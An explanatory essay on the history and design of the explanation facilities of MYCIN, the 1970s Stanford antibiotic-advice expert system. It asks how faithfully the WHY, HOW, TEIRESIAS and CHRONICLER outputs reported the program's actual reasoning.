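# Whether MYCIN-era expert system explanations revealed their actual reasoning

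## MYCIN, its rules, and four things an explanation could reveal

MYCIN was a computer program that advised physicians on which organisms were probably causing a bacterial infection and which antibiotics to give. Computer scientists and physicians at Stanford University built it in the 1970s. The program asked questions about the patient one at a time, then printed a diagnosis and a prescription. The physician could type WHY in reply to a question to see the program's reason for asking it, or HOW to see the way it had reached a conclusion. The answers read like an account of the program's reasoning. Whether they were one depends on which of at least four different things "its reasoning" refers to.

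MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge taken from human experts. An expert system stores this knowledge in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine, which is the code that applies it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 retrospective by the Stanford group that built MYCIN, says that people must also be able to understand such a program and easily add new knowledge to it.

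### What MYCIN did, and how well

MYCIN, named for the ending that many antibiotic names share, began as a plan for a program to flag inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. Stanley Cohen, the head of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, thought of it with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the medical student Edward Shortliffe while they were working on a program that warned of drug interactions. There was a need for it. In a 1972 study that they cite, a panel reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients on antibiotics and judged only 13% of the decisions rational. But a program that could criticise prescriptions would have to be expert at choosing them, so it might as well give the advice itself.

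The choice is hard mainly because a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism growing in a sample, and a very sick patient can't wait that long. So the physician has to act on early clues, such as the organism's shape, whether it grows without oxygen, and how it reacts to the Gram stain, a dye test that divides most bacteria into two large groups. MYCIN worked from the same clues. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The program ends with four candidate organisms and recommends a single drug, gentamicin, to cover all of them.

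MYCIN gave good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all hundred prescriptions without knowing that some came from a program. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five Stanford faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. Ten cases is not many, and MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of eighty, so it is safer to conclude that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists than that it was better. Two earlier evaluations, on blood infections, had put approval near 75%. The builders write in *The Problem of Evaluation* that this discouraged them until the blinded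 study showed that specialists don't generally reach 75% either when their colleagues judge them.

The raters in the meningitis study saw prescriptions but no explanations, so their ratings don't measure how well MYCIN explained itself. There is also no evidence from practice. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, the builders report that they had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and that they stopped work on its infectious-disease knowledge in 1978. The program needed expensive computers and covered a narrow range of illness. Physicians also had to type answers to around 50 or 60 questions in each consultation, when telephoning a specialist was easier. Judgments about MYCIN's explanations therefore rest on transcripts, the program's design and what its builders wrote.

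### The rules and how the program used them

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of rules. A rule is an if-then statement with a premise, made of one or more clauses, and a conclusion. The original system had 200 of them, according to Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, and by 1978 there were almost 500. The builders wrote them in LISP, a programming language, and the program could translate them into English. RULE009, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print in both forms, is one of the shortest:

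| | LISP | English |
|---|---|---|
| If | `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | the gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| and | `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | the morphology of the organism is coccus |
| then | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

A coccus is a round bacterium, and *Neisseria* is a genus that includes one of the causes of meningitis. CNTXT stands for whichever organism is under discussion. The computer executed the LISP in the middle column, and the program translated it mechanically into the English in the right-hand column. The rules used a small set of LISP functions, each with its own sentence pattern, and the program filled in the blanks.

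The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that MYCIN attached to a conclusion and presented as the strength of the evidence for it. A value of 1 meant certainty that the conclusion was true, -1 meant certainty that it was false, and 0 meant either no evidence or equal evidence for and against it.

The inference engine applied the rules by backward chaining. It started from a goal, found the rules that could conclude something about that goal, and treated their premises as new goals, until it reached something it could find out only by asking. Three rules are enough to show this. The first two simplify rules that appear in van Melle's transcripts, and the third completes the chain:

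- Rule A: if the organism is causing significant disease, then it needs treatment.
- Rule B: if the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism is not a contaminant, then the organism is causing significant disease.
- Rule C: if the sample is blood, then it came from a normally sterile site.

The goal is to find out whether the organism needs treatment. Only Rule A has a conclusion about that, and its premise is not yet known, so the engine's next goal is to find out whether the organism is causing significant disease. Rule B has a conclusion about that. Its first clause concerns the site, which leads to Rule C, and Rule C depends on what the sample is. No rule has a conclusion about the sample, so the program prompts the physician for it. Suppose the physician answers "blood". Rule C then succeeds, which satisfies the first clause of Rule B. The engine moves to the second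 clause, again finds no rule, and prompts the physician to say whether the organism is a contaminant. The physician answers no. Rule B succeeds, then Rule A, and the program reports that the organism needs treatment.

If the physician had answered "throat" to the first question, Rule B would have failed at its first clause and the question about contamination would never have appeared.

MYCIN did the same thing on a larger scale, with some differences described in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975). Unless one rule settled the matter with certainty, it tried every rule relevant to the goal instead of stopping at the first that succeeded, because most medical evidence is partial and some of it conflicts. It also widened its goals. When a rule depended on whether the organism was *E. coli*, the program tried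 to determine the organism's identity in general, so questions on one topic tended to come together. For laboratory results, it asked the physician first and used the rules only if the physician didn't know.

### Why the builders wanted explanations

The builders' recollections differ on how early explanation became a goal. In the opening chapter of their book, they call it a major design requirement from the start. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they write that it would be misleading to call it a primary focus of the original conception, and that they can no longer recall when the idea first came up. It was a goal by October 1973, when their first grant application listed an interactive explanation facility as one of three things the group proposed to develop, along with the consultation program and a way for experts to teach it new rules.

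The first working part of MYCIN's explanation system was a debugging aid, a command called RULE that Shortliffe added to display the rule the program was working on when it asked a question. The rule appeared in LISP, which suited Shortliffe but would have been useless to almost any physician. At the group's weekly meetings, people noticed that the same rule in English would give the physician a partial justification for the question, which led to a mechanism for translating the rules. In the group's first journal article, in 1973, this was the only explanation MYCIN could offer.

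An essay by Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published at about the same time, changed the group's ambitions. Gorry's team had built a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a method that weighs the probabilities and values of outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry was still dissatisfied. Gorry argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to be able to "explain the reasons for its actions" in terms a physician could understand. It had to identify the steps of the deduction and the facts it had used, so that the expert could correct them.

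Gorry wanted the steps and the facts so that the program could be repaired. The Stanford group extended his argument to the physicians who would eventually receive the advice, even though they would not be repairing the program. The group also recognised that RULE, which showed only the current rule, fell short of Gorry's standard. Over the next two years Randall Davis, a graduate student on the project, replaced RULE with WHY and added HOW, so that a user could move up and down the whole chain of rules.

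MYCIN's builders assumed that physicians would not take advice from a source they couldn't examine, partly because a physician who prescribes a drug without understanding why it is appropriate may be legally negligent. A later survey of 200 physicians supported this assumption, as respondents ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind. Davis and colleagues write that the wish to avoid a "black box" was perhaps the main motive for choosing symbolic rules over a method that relied entirely on statistics.

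Looking back, MYCIN's builders named five overlapping purposes for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They thought that persuading users required the same view into the knowledge base and the line of reasoning that understanding did. That may be true of a program that has good rules and reports its reasoning accurately, but an explanation can also persuade a user without reflecting how the program reached its conclusion. Someone looking for a faulty rule needs an accurate report, even if it is ugly, so such an explanation would not help them.

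### Faithful, complete and convincing

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the output, and complete if it leaves out nothing that affected the output. An explanation can convince people without being faithful or complete, and neither property guarantees that it will.

In the three-rule case, suppose the physician asks why the organism needs treatment. "Because the patient has a high fever" might well be persuasive, since fever is a common sign of infection, but it is unfaithful because none of the three rules involves fever. "Because the sample was blood" is faithful but incomplete, because the answer about contamination mattered just as much, and a different answer would have blocked the conclusion. A printout of all three rules with both of the physician's answers would be faithful and complete, but it might still fail to persuade a physician who sees no reason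 to believe Rule B.

This vocabulary is newer than MYCIN. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set it out for language-processing models in 2020, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They called an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing, and they warned against taking plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers who study language models still use "faithful" in essentially this sense.

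The definition doesn't specify what the "reasoning process" includes, and this isn't obvious even in the toy case. MYCIN produced questions as well as conclusions, and swapping the two clauses of Rule B would change which question the physician sees first without changing the final conclusion. A complete explanation of the question must therefore include the order of the clauses, while a complete explanation of the conclusion can omit it.

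### Four senses of "its actual reasoning"

Whether MYCIN's explanations revealed its actual reasoning is therefore really four questions, and the answer need not be the same for each.

In the narrowest sense, the program's reasoning is its inference steps, meaning the rules it applied and the facts it applied them to. In the toy case, these are Rules C, B and A and the physician's two answers. This is roughly what Gorry asked for. It is also the easiest sense to test, because one can compare an explanation with the rule trace, the program's record of which rules it tried, which succeeded and what they concluded.

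The reasoning can also include control, which is whatever determined the order of goals, rules and questions. The toy program asks about the sample before it asks about contamination because somebody wrote the clauses of Rule B in that order. That person may have thought that contamination isn't worth asking about until one knows where the sample came from, in which case the order serves a plan and is better called "strategy". Or the order may be arbitrary, since one clause had to come first.

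An explanation could also reveal a rule's grounds, or justification, meaning the causal, factual or social reasons why the rule is correct. Bacteria live on the skin and in the throat and gut of healthy people, so finding them there proves little. Blood is normally sterile, so bacteria in a blood sample point to an infection, unless they got in while someone was drawing the sample or handling it in the laboratory. These facts make Rule B sensible, but one can apply it correctly for years without knowing them.

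People on the project saw early that a user who typed WHY might want something other than the inference steps. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Davis, who wrote the command, pointed out in 1976 that the question could be about other things, particularly the justification of rules and the planning behind them. William Clancey, who had joined the project as a doctoral student, later named these two kinds of knowledge "support" and "strategic" in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*.

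Last, MYCIN's "reasoning" could mean the thinking of the specialists whose knowledge its rules were meant to hold. The rules came from physicians, but the builders did not promise to reproduce how physicians think. Scott and colleagues write that a consultation program "need not be a psychological model", so long as it uses similar knowledge to a human expert's and arrives at similar answers. By that standard, it is not a flaw for a program to reason quite unlike a physician. The difference would still matter to a student who read the explanations to learn how specialists diagnose infections, and education was one of the builders' five purposes.

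## How the WHY and HOW commands produced their answers

MYCIN answered WHY and HOW from a record that its inference engine wrote while it ran. Randall Davis designed the record and wrote both commands, which became part of TEIRESIAS, a program he built for his doctoral thesis. TEIRESIAS ran alongside MYCIN. It let users inspect MYCIN's reasoning and let a medical expert correct the rules without going through a programmer.

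Davis later described the design in a book chapter, *Explanation* (1980). He assumed that a program can explain itself by replaying what it did, as long as the replay is at the right level of detail. A chess program that reported only that it had picked the best move would leave out how it compared the moves, while a list of operations on the processor's registers would obscure its reasoning about chess. For MYCIN, Davis chose the rule as the level of detail. An attempt to apply one rule was the smallest event in the record, so an explanation could include nothing smaller.

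### The history tree and the templates

The record took the form of a tree, which the builders called the history tree. Each node stood for a goal and held the number of any question MYCIN had asked about it, the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded. If a rule had failed, the node also held the reason. Scott and colleagues print part of such a tree, which looks like this in plainer words:

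- Goal: the identity of ORGANISM-1. Question 7. Rules tried: RULE009 (failed at clause 1), RULE003 (succeeded), and others.
  - Goal: the Gram stain of ORGANISM-1. Question 11. No rules.
  - Goal: the category of ORGANISM-1. Rules tried: RULE037 (succeeded), and others.
    - Goal: whether the infection with ORGANISM-1 is hospital-acquired. Question 15. No rules.

The goals formed a tree, in which one goal sat beneath another when a rule for the upper goal needed the lower one. The category was beneath the identity because RULE003 has a clause about the category, and the hospital question was beneath the category because of a clause in RULE037. WHY moved up the tree, from a question to the goal it served and the rule that connected them, while HOW moved down, from a goal or clause to the rules or answers that had settled it.

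The program translated rules using templates, one for each of the 60 primitive LISP functions, such as SAME and CONCLUDE, that made up the rules. The template for CONCLUDE lists an object, an attribute, a value, the certainty of the premise and a certainty factor. The program also used the templates for tasks such as finding every rule that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*. It took the rules that drew conclusions about identity and kept those with NEISSERIA in the value slot. The templates also let it go through a rule's premise clause by clause and separate the clauses already satisfied from those still open, as WHY required.

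### One exchange, line by line

Scott and colleagues' sample exchange begins at question 15, where MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the infection is hospital-acquired. The physician types WHY twice to move up two levels, then types HOW 1.3 and HOW 1.1 to ask about two numbered lines in the first answer. The answers use the terms "facultative", for bacteria that grow with or without oxygen, "anaerobic", for bacteria that grow without it, and "Enterobacteriaceae", for a family of mostly gut-dwelling bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

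| Command | Line | Content of the line | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First WHY | 1.0 | This will help determine the organism's category | The next goal up in the tree |
| | 1.1 to 1.3 | Already established: the organism is Gram-negative, a rod, and facultative | The clauses of RULE037 that earlier findings satisfied |
| | 1.4 | If, in addition, the infection is not hospital-acquired | The clause of RULE037 still open |
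| | | Then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) for Enterobacteriaceae, and weakly suggestive evidence (.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | The two conclusions of RULE037 |
| Second WHY | 2.0 | The category will help determine the organism's identity | The goal above that |
| | 2.1 | Already established: the blood culture came from a sterile source | The satisfied clause of RULE003 |
| | 2.2 | If, in addition, the organism shares certain properties with a member of its category | The open clause of RULE003 |
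| | | Then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that it is that member | The conclusion of RULE003 |
| HOW 1.3 | 3.1 and 3.2 | RULE027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic | The rule and its conclusions, stored under the goal of finding the aerobicity |
| HOW 1.1 | | The physician said so, in answer to question 11 | The question number stored under the Gram-stain goal |

Before each answer, MYCIN also printed the question back in full, such as why it was important to determine the organism's category. A bare WHY can mean several things, and the full question let the physician see how the program had interpreted it.

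In line 1.3, the first WHY answer lists "facultative" among the things already established, with no sign of doubt. The physician has to ask HOW 1.3 to learn that the evidence for it was .8, with .2 for anaerobic. Nothing in the first answer is false, and the missing number was already in the record, but a physician who stopped after WHY would have thought the finding was more certain than it was.

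The tree and the dialogue give the same question numbers, 11 and 15, but differ on RULE009, which applies to organisms that are Gram-negative and round. The tree shows the rule failing at clause 1, the Gram stain, but line 1.1 lists the organism as Gram-negative. For a Gram-negative rod, the rule should have failed at clause 2, the shape. This is probably a mistake in a drawing meant only as an illustration. Readers can catch it because they can compare the rule, the record and the explanation.

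### Questions in English

WHY and HOW started from the question MYCIN had just asked. For anything else, the physician could type a question in ordinary English during or after the consultation. Shortliffe wrote the first version of this question answerer. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, he did not want to attempt serious research on natural language, and Ken Colby, who was working on the conversational program PARRY, suggested that he make do with keyword search, which he did. Carli Scott then expanded the question answerer, at first as a master's project.

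Scott and colleagues call the program's methods crude and describe how it answered the question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" The program used a dictionary of about 1,400 words to replace each word with a standard synonym, so that "decide" became "conclude". It then compared the result with about 50 patterns and classified the question as a request for rules. It used a scoring scheme to identify contamination as the topic, then listed the ten rules with a conclusion about contamination and offered to print any of them.

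Each type of question went to its own routine, which the builders called a specialist. The specialist for questions such as "How do you know that the culture was from a sterile source?" checked the history tree to see whether the information came from a rule, from the physician or from both. It then chose a stock sentence and filled in the rule number, the value and the certainty factor. Other specialists answered questions about conclusions MYCIN had not reached or rules it had not used.

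One of these answers shows how much a specialist could work out. The physician asks why MYCIN did not use RULE112, and MYCIN replies that this would have been circular. It offers to print the circle, and the physician accepts. To identify the organism, MYCIN tried RULE021, which needed information about an earlier organism that might be the same one. That led to RULE005, which needed the current organism's aerobicity, then to RULE031, which needed its category, and then to RULE112, which needed its identity, the fact MYCIN was already trying to find.

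The question answerer was weaker at working out what the user meant. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the group reviewed examples of poor answers and found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. The program did not keep track of the conversation, so users had to restate the subject in each question. An answer could therefore report MYCIN's reasoning accurately and still be useless, because it answered a different question from the one the physician had in mind.

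### Skipping the obvious steps

A full chain of rules can be tedious. RULE140, for example, concludes with certainty that a Gram-positive rod belongs to the category of Gram-positive rods, and no physician needs to read that. Davis therefore let the user add a number to WHY, to skip several steps at once. This required some measure of how far apart two goals are. He used the negative logarithm of the rule's certainty factor:

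distance of a step = −log(certainty factor)

A rule with a certainty factor of 1 has a distance of zero, which suits rules like RULE140 that are true by definition. The distance grows as the evidence gets weaker. TEIRESIAS added up the distances from the current question to the top of the tree and scaled the total to 10.

In Davis's example in *Explanation*, MYCIN has asked whether the organism was present in significant numbers. Three rules link this question to the choice of organisms to treat. RULE054, with a certainty factor of .9, uses the numbers to decide whether the organism is causing significant disease. RULE021, with a factor of 1, uses that conclusion to decide whether the site of the culture is a place of infection. RULE095, with a factor of .9, uses the place of infection to decide which organisms the therapy should cover. The distances, which are the negative natural logarithms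 of these factors, are about 0.105, 0 and 0.105. Together they covered roughly two-fifths of the way to the top, so WHY 4 merged the three steps into a single answer: the program was asking about the numbers to determine which organisms to cover. If that was too abrupt, the EXPLAIN command would go over the same reasoning in smaller steps.

Davis called the measure "clearly imperfect". Certainty factors are not probabilities, so there is no formal reason to take their logarithms, and the measure ignores what the user already knows. It also gives a rule with a certainty factor of .2 a distance of about 1.6, fifteen times that of a rule with .9, though the first rule may be no harder to understand. Davis defended the measure only as a way to get more or less detail. The merged answer is faithful but incomplete, since it leaves out all three rules and the two goals between them, but the user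 has asked for those omissions and can undo them.

### Using explanations to repair the rules

Davis also wanted TEIRESIAS to help an expert find mistakes in the knowledge base. *Explanation* includes a full session dated 24 November 1976. So that one example would show every feature, Davis created the mistake himself by deleting a rule and all references to it. He is also the user in the transcript, who logs in as the expert.

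The patient is a 34-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The organism is a Gram-negative rod that grew both with and without oxygen, and the infection is not hospital-acquired. After 27 questions, MYCIN names two possible organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objects that one organism is missing and that *Pseudomonas* should not be there. TEIRESIAS deals with *Pseudomonas* first because the builders had learned from experience to start with answers that should not have appeared. One underlying fault often causes several such answers.

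The expert chooses to track down the fault personally, using the ordinary explanation commands. TEIRESIAS prints the rule responsible: if an organism's category is not known, and it is a Gram-negative, facultative rod, then there is weakly suggestive evidence (.3) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert uses HOW to ask about the first clause, that the category is not known. No rule had determined the category, and two rules, RULE050 and RULE116, had failed. Using HOW on each shows that RULE050 required a hospital-acquired infection and that RULE116 required, among other things, meningitis and a patient no more than about two months old.

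So there was nothing wrong with the *Pseudomonas* rule. MYCIN should have been able to work out the organism's probable category, but it had no rule for doing so in a patient like this one. The category stayed unknown, so a rule meant for unknown categories succeeded. The expert tells TEIRESIAS that a new rule is needed, and TEIRESIAS numbers it RULE383 and prompts for its first clause.

This is reasonable evidence that the explanations were faithful, because a misleading report of which rules had failed would have led the expert to the wrong place. But this is only one case, and the user had planted the fault. In *Conclusions* (1980), the last chapter of the same account, Davis writes that no users had yet tested TEIRESIAS rigorously.

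The session also shows that HOW gave different answers to different users. TEIRESIAS listed the failed rules because this user was looking for a fault, but it left them out for other users on the grounds that they are not normally helpful. Here the failed rules explained the wrong diagnosis. A physician who typed the same command during an ordinary consultation would have learned that the category was unknown, but not that MYCIN had tried two rules or why both had failed.

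TEIRESIAS interpreted new rules with the help of what Davis called rule models. A rule model describes what the rules with a given kind of conclusion have in common. TEIRESIAS built the models itself by reading the rules and collecting statistics on them, and it updated the affected models after each new rule. It used them to help interpret the expert's English and to check whether a new rule lacked something that similar rules usually contained. If something was missing, it suggested an addition.

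The question answerer also used the models to answer general questions. When a user typed "How do you decide that an organism might be Pseudomonas aeruginosa?", it replied that the relevant rules generally used the site of the culture, the Gram stain and the shape, and that the last two tended to appear together. It then listed five rules. Scott and colleagues say that such answers give some information about strategies. That seems generous, because the inference engine did not use the models to reach a diagnosis. The answer accurately summarises what the experts had written down, but two clauses may appear together in most rules because of a deliberate strategy or merely because one person wrote most of the rules.

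### Were the answers faithful by construction?

Davis ranked accuracy above every other design goal, including comprehensibility. He admits in *Explanation* to having felt the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to justify to a layman. But the case for trusting the explanations doesn't have to rest on his having resisted it, because the design itself seems to guarantee their accuracy:

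1. The rule that MYCIN printed was the rule that it executed.
2. The inference engine recorded its steps as it took them.
3. The translation from LISP into English preserved the content of the rule.
4. Therefore, the explanation accurately reported the steps that led to the question or conclusion.

Canned text is a simpler way to make a program explain itself, but its explanations can become outdated when the code changes. The programmer writes an English sentence for each piece of code, and the program prints that sentence when a user asks about the code. Suppose someone adds a third condition to Rule B from the three-rule example, requiring the sample to be less than a week old. A canned sentence would still list two conditions until somebody rewrote it, whereas a translation made from the rule would list all three the next time anyone typed WHY.

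Scott and colleagues similarly compare storing a description of every rule with storing a description of every primitive. The first approach requires a new description whenever someone adds a rule, which the second avoids if the rule uses the standard parts. MYCIN used the second approach, so its builders had to maintain phrases only for the primitives and the medical terms.

Within a single consultation, the first premise holds because, as Davis points out, the explanation routines examined the same code that the inference engine was about to execute. A consultation is harder to reconstruct later. The history tree, at least as Scott and colleagues draw it, identifies rules by number without including their text, and a number did not always refer to the same rule. In Davis's example, RULE021 concludes that the site of a culture is a place of infection, while in one of Scott and colleagues'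 transcripts it supplies evidence that an organism is *E. coli*. A stored trace would therefore be reliable only together with the version of the knowledge base that produced it.

The second premise is true of what MYCIN had already done, because Davis added code to the engine that recorded each attempt to use a rule. But users could also ask HOW about a goal that MYCIN had not finished with, and the record had no answer for that. TEIRESIAS instead used special code to simulate what the engine would do next. In one example, it lists two rules that "may" prove useful later, after discarding any that the patient's data had already ruled out. This answer is a prediction, and its accuracy depends on how well the simulation matches the engine.

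Some questions did not come from a rule. The first eight or nine in each consultation belonged to MYCIN's start-up procedure. Whenever a new culture or organism came up, MYCIN also asked for certain standard facts about it, because clinicians are used to presenting cases that way. If the physician typed WHY at one of these questions, there was no rule to print, so Davis wrote a special answer. For the site of a culture, TEIRESIAS printed that this was one of two standard attributes of a culture, and that it was "very important" for identifying an organism and "significant" for deciding whether the organism was a contaminant. The first statement was the real reason for the question. TEIRESIAS generated the ratings of importance by counting how many rules of each kind mentioned the site. MYCIN had not used those counts in asking the question, although Davis says that the builders chose the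 standard attributes because they tend to be the most informative.

The argument needs the most qualification where the program translated clauses into English. A translated clause might state that the organism *is* facultative, but its primitive, SAME, tests only whether the certainty factor is above .2. Another primitive, translated as "not known with certainty", covers anything from .2 up to, but not including, 1. Davis found that such stock phrases were often unclear, and had TEIRESIAS print the numerical range at the end of the explanation when a user asked how the program would establish such a clause.

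He had to make a similar repair to the answer "You said so". Suppose a physician has told MYCIN that a sample is blood, and a rule later refers to a normally sterile site. If the physician asks how the program established that the site is sterile, the literal answer from the record is "You said so". But the physician said only "blood", and may not know which sites count as sterile, so TEIRESIAS added a list of the sterile sites to the reply.

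Even where the translation kept the content, it could be very hard to read. The open clause of RULE003, which the table above paraphrases, requires that the organism and a member of its category "agree with respect to the following properties: air conformation". This apparently means their need for oxygen and their shape, which a physician might not work out from the wording.

None of the three premises covers the inference engine. MYCIN could read its rules, but Scott and colleagues state that they did not try to make it read the engine's code. Instead, programmers wrote their own understanding of the engine into the specialists. When MYCIN reported that it had skipped RULE112 to avoid circular reasoning, it took the chain of goals and rules from its records. But the claim that the engine skips rules for this reason was true only because a programmer had described the engine correctly.

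MYCIN's explanations could therefore become outdated, just as canned text could. Davis concedes in *Explanation* that almost any change to the program's control structure required a matching change to the explanation routines. If someone had changed the control structure without updating the routines, MYCIN would have kept describing the old one. This left less to update than a canned sentence for every rule, but a mistake would have affected every explanation that relied on the outdated description.

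Davis would have preferred to give TEIRESIAS a description of the control structure that it could consult. He thought this was possible in principle, since a programmer can read unfamiliar code and explain what it does. The source code alone would have been a poor description, because it contains too much detail and too little about what the programmer intended. His example is CAR, the LISP operation that returns the first element of a list. Inside a loop, the programmer may well be using it to get the *next* element, but the code doesn't record that intention.

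The argument therefore gives good reason to believe MYCIN's reports of which rules it applied to which facts, but that is a fairly narrow claim. The same design also limited what users could find out. WHY could not explain why MYCIN had asked one question instead of another, why a bacterium caught in hospital is more likely to be *Pseudomonas*, or any decision that MYCIN made outside its rules. Davis considered the choice of drugs the most serious case, because much of that process was in complex LISP code that left no trace in the history tree.

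## Explaining drug choices, rejected conclusions and certainty numbers

Clancey made MYCIN's drug choices explainable by replacing the old LISP code with a new algorithm. The old code had to find the best drug for each likely organism while prescribing as few drugs as possible, and these aims often conflict. Four organisms may have four different best drugs, but a patient should rarely get more than two, because of interactions, side effects and cost. Clancey recalls in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that the group patched the code for one special case after another until they could no longer tell what effect a change would have. Keeping records for the explanation system also became harder, and the logic was too confusing to explain easily anyway.

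MYCIN could already explain rules, so the obvious remedy was to turn the code into rules. This only partly worked, because choosing a set of drugs means going through combinations one after another, and if-then rules express that kind of repetition poorly. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the builders could not put the entire algorithm into rules. They settled on using ordinary code to propose treatments and rules to evaluate them.

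### Ranking, proposing and testing

The new algorithm, which the computer scientists Mostow and Swartout later analysed, had three steps:

1. Rank. For each organism separately, the program took a list of suitable drugs and used rules to sort them into first, second and third choices. One typical rule made a drug a third choice if the organism growing in the patient's sample appeared to be resistant to it.
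2. Propose. The program picked a combination of drugs from these lists, following a fixed series of instructions about how many to take from each rank.
3. Test. The program checked that the combination covered all the most likely organisms and that no two drugs belonged to the same class. It then applied rules about the patient's allergies, age, pregnancy and so on. These rules came last because they took the most computing.

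The first combination to pass every test became MYCIN's recommendation. Clancey reports that the algorithm gave acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients. The instructions for proposing drugs began like this:

| Instruction | Drugs to pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | One first choice |
| 2 | Two first choices |
| 3 | One first choice and one second choice |
| 4 | One first choice and one third choice |

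Any treatment could be reduced to a row of this table, which gave the program a simple way to compare treatments. In one of Clancey's examples, a user disagrees with MYCIN's prescription of chloramphenicol and gentamicin and enters ampicillin and gentamicin instead. The program looks up the rank of each drug for each organism:

| Organism | MYCIN's treatment | User's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *Staphylococcus* | Gentamicin (second choice) | Gentamicin (second choice) |
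| *E. coli* | Chloramphenicol (first choice) | Ampicillin with gentamicin (first choice) |
| *Klebsiella* | Chloramphenicol with gentamicin (first choice) | Gentamicin alone (third choice) |
| *Pseudomonas* (less likely) | Gentamicin (second choice) | Gentamicin (second choice) |

The comparison considers only the three most likely organisms and gives each drug its lowest rank for any of them. MYCIN's treatment matches instruction 3 because chloramphenicol is a first choice and gentamicin is a second choice, due to *Staphylococcus*. The user's treatment matches instruction 4 because ampicillin is a first choice but gentamicin drops to third choice, due to *Klebsiella*. Since instruction 3 comes before instruction 4, MYCIN reports that the user's prescription is not as good.

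MYCIN had not compared these two treatments during the consultation, because it had accepted its own at instruction 3 and never reached instruction 4. The comparison is still faithful, because the order of the instructions did determine which treatment was chosen. But it gives no medical reason for that order. Clancey also wanted the program to justify its initial rankings and medical criteria, but could offer only written notes with references.

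MYCIN's wording was also less precise than its calculation. In another example, it called an alternative treatment "substantially inferior" because it "requires more drugs or drugs that are not as good". Both treatments contained two drugs, so only the second reason applied. The user had to ask for details to learn this.

### CHRONICLER and the order of its reasons

Clancey called the explanation program CHRONICLER. Whenever the algorithm made a decision about a drug, it attached a trace to that drug, and CHRONICLER used a diagram of the algorithm's steps to retrieve the traces. It then printed the reasons a prescribed drug had moved from one step to the next, or the reason MYCIN had dropped a drug. This was manageable because there were fewer than 50 drugs and 25 criteria, and because users' only basic question was why MYCIN had or had not prescribed a particular drug for a particular organism.

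For example, when a user asks why MYCIN recommended chloramphenicol for *E. coli*, CHRONICLER lists three reasons: the drug is a treatment of choice for *E. coli* in meningitis, the organism is sensitive to it, and there were no contraindications. It adds that chloramphenicol was part of the recommendation that covered all the organisms with the fewest drugs.

The explanation gives the real reasons for the prescription but changes the order of the steps. The algorithm put chloramphenicol into a combination first and checked for contraindications afterwards, but Clancey put the tests before the proposal to make the explanation clearer. A physician could easily conclude that MYCIN screens every drug and then combines the safe ones. That mistake is harmless, because a drug had to satisfy all the conditions whatever their order. But a programmer trying to find out why the algorithm had wasted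 time on unsuitable combinations would need the real order.

CHRONICLER also relied on sentences that programmers had written in advance. Each medical criterion had a sentence with blanks for the drug and the organism. For example, a drug "was discounted for" an organism "because it was not definite" that the organism was sensitive to it. The trace showed that the program had applied the criterion, but the sentence was accurate only if the programmer had described the criterion correctly, which is the weakness of canned text on a small scale. When the decision came from rules rather than LISP code, CHRONICLER could give more detail. A user who asked why MYCIN had not suggested penicillin for *Staphylococcus* could see which drugs the organism was definitely sensitive to and which two rules had established this. But CHRONICLER could not explain why a criterion had *not* applied, because the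 prewritten sentences didn't list the conditions for applying each criterion.

### Why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion

CHRONICLER could explain why a drug was left out only if the algorithm had recorded a reason. In the example above, before entering their own treatment, the user had asked why MYCIN didn't give ampicillin with gentamicin for *E. coli*. CHRONICLER found no recorded objection, so it replied that the pair was a plausible choice which MYCIN had not explicitly rejected, but that the best therapy did not include it. The user got the reason later, from the comparison of ranks.

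The record of MYCIN's diagnoses had a similar gap. The history tree included rules MYCIN had tried without success, but not rules it had never tried. To explain why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion, the question answerer searched the knowledge base for every rule that could have led to it, then worked out what had stopped each one.

Scott and colleagues give an example in which a user asks why MYCIN ruled out *Streptococcus*. The program finds that only RULE033 could have identified the organism as *Streptococcus*, and reports that this rule did not succeed. When the user asks for details, MYCIN replies that clause 2 of the rule, which requires the organism to be round, was "already known to be false", so "the rule was never tried". The user then asks why MYCIN doesn't think the organism is round. MYCIN answers that the organism is definitely a rod, which rules out every other shape.

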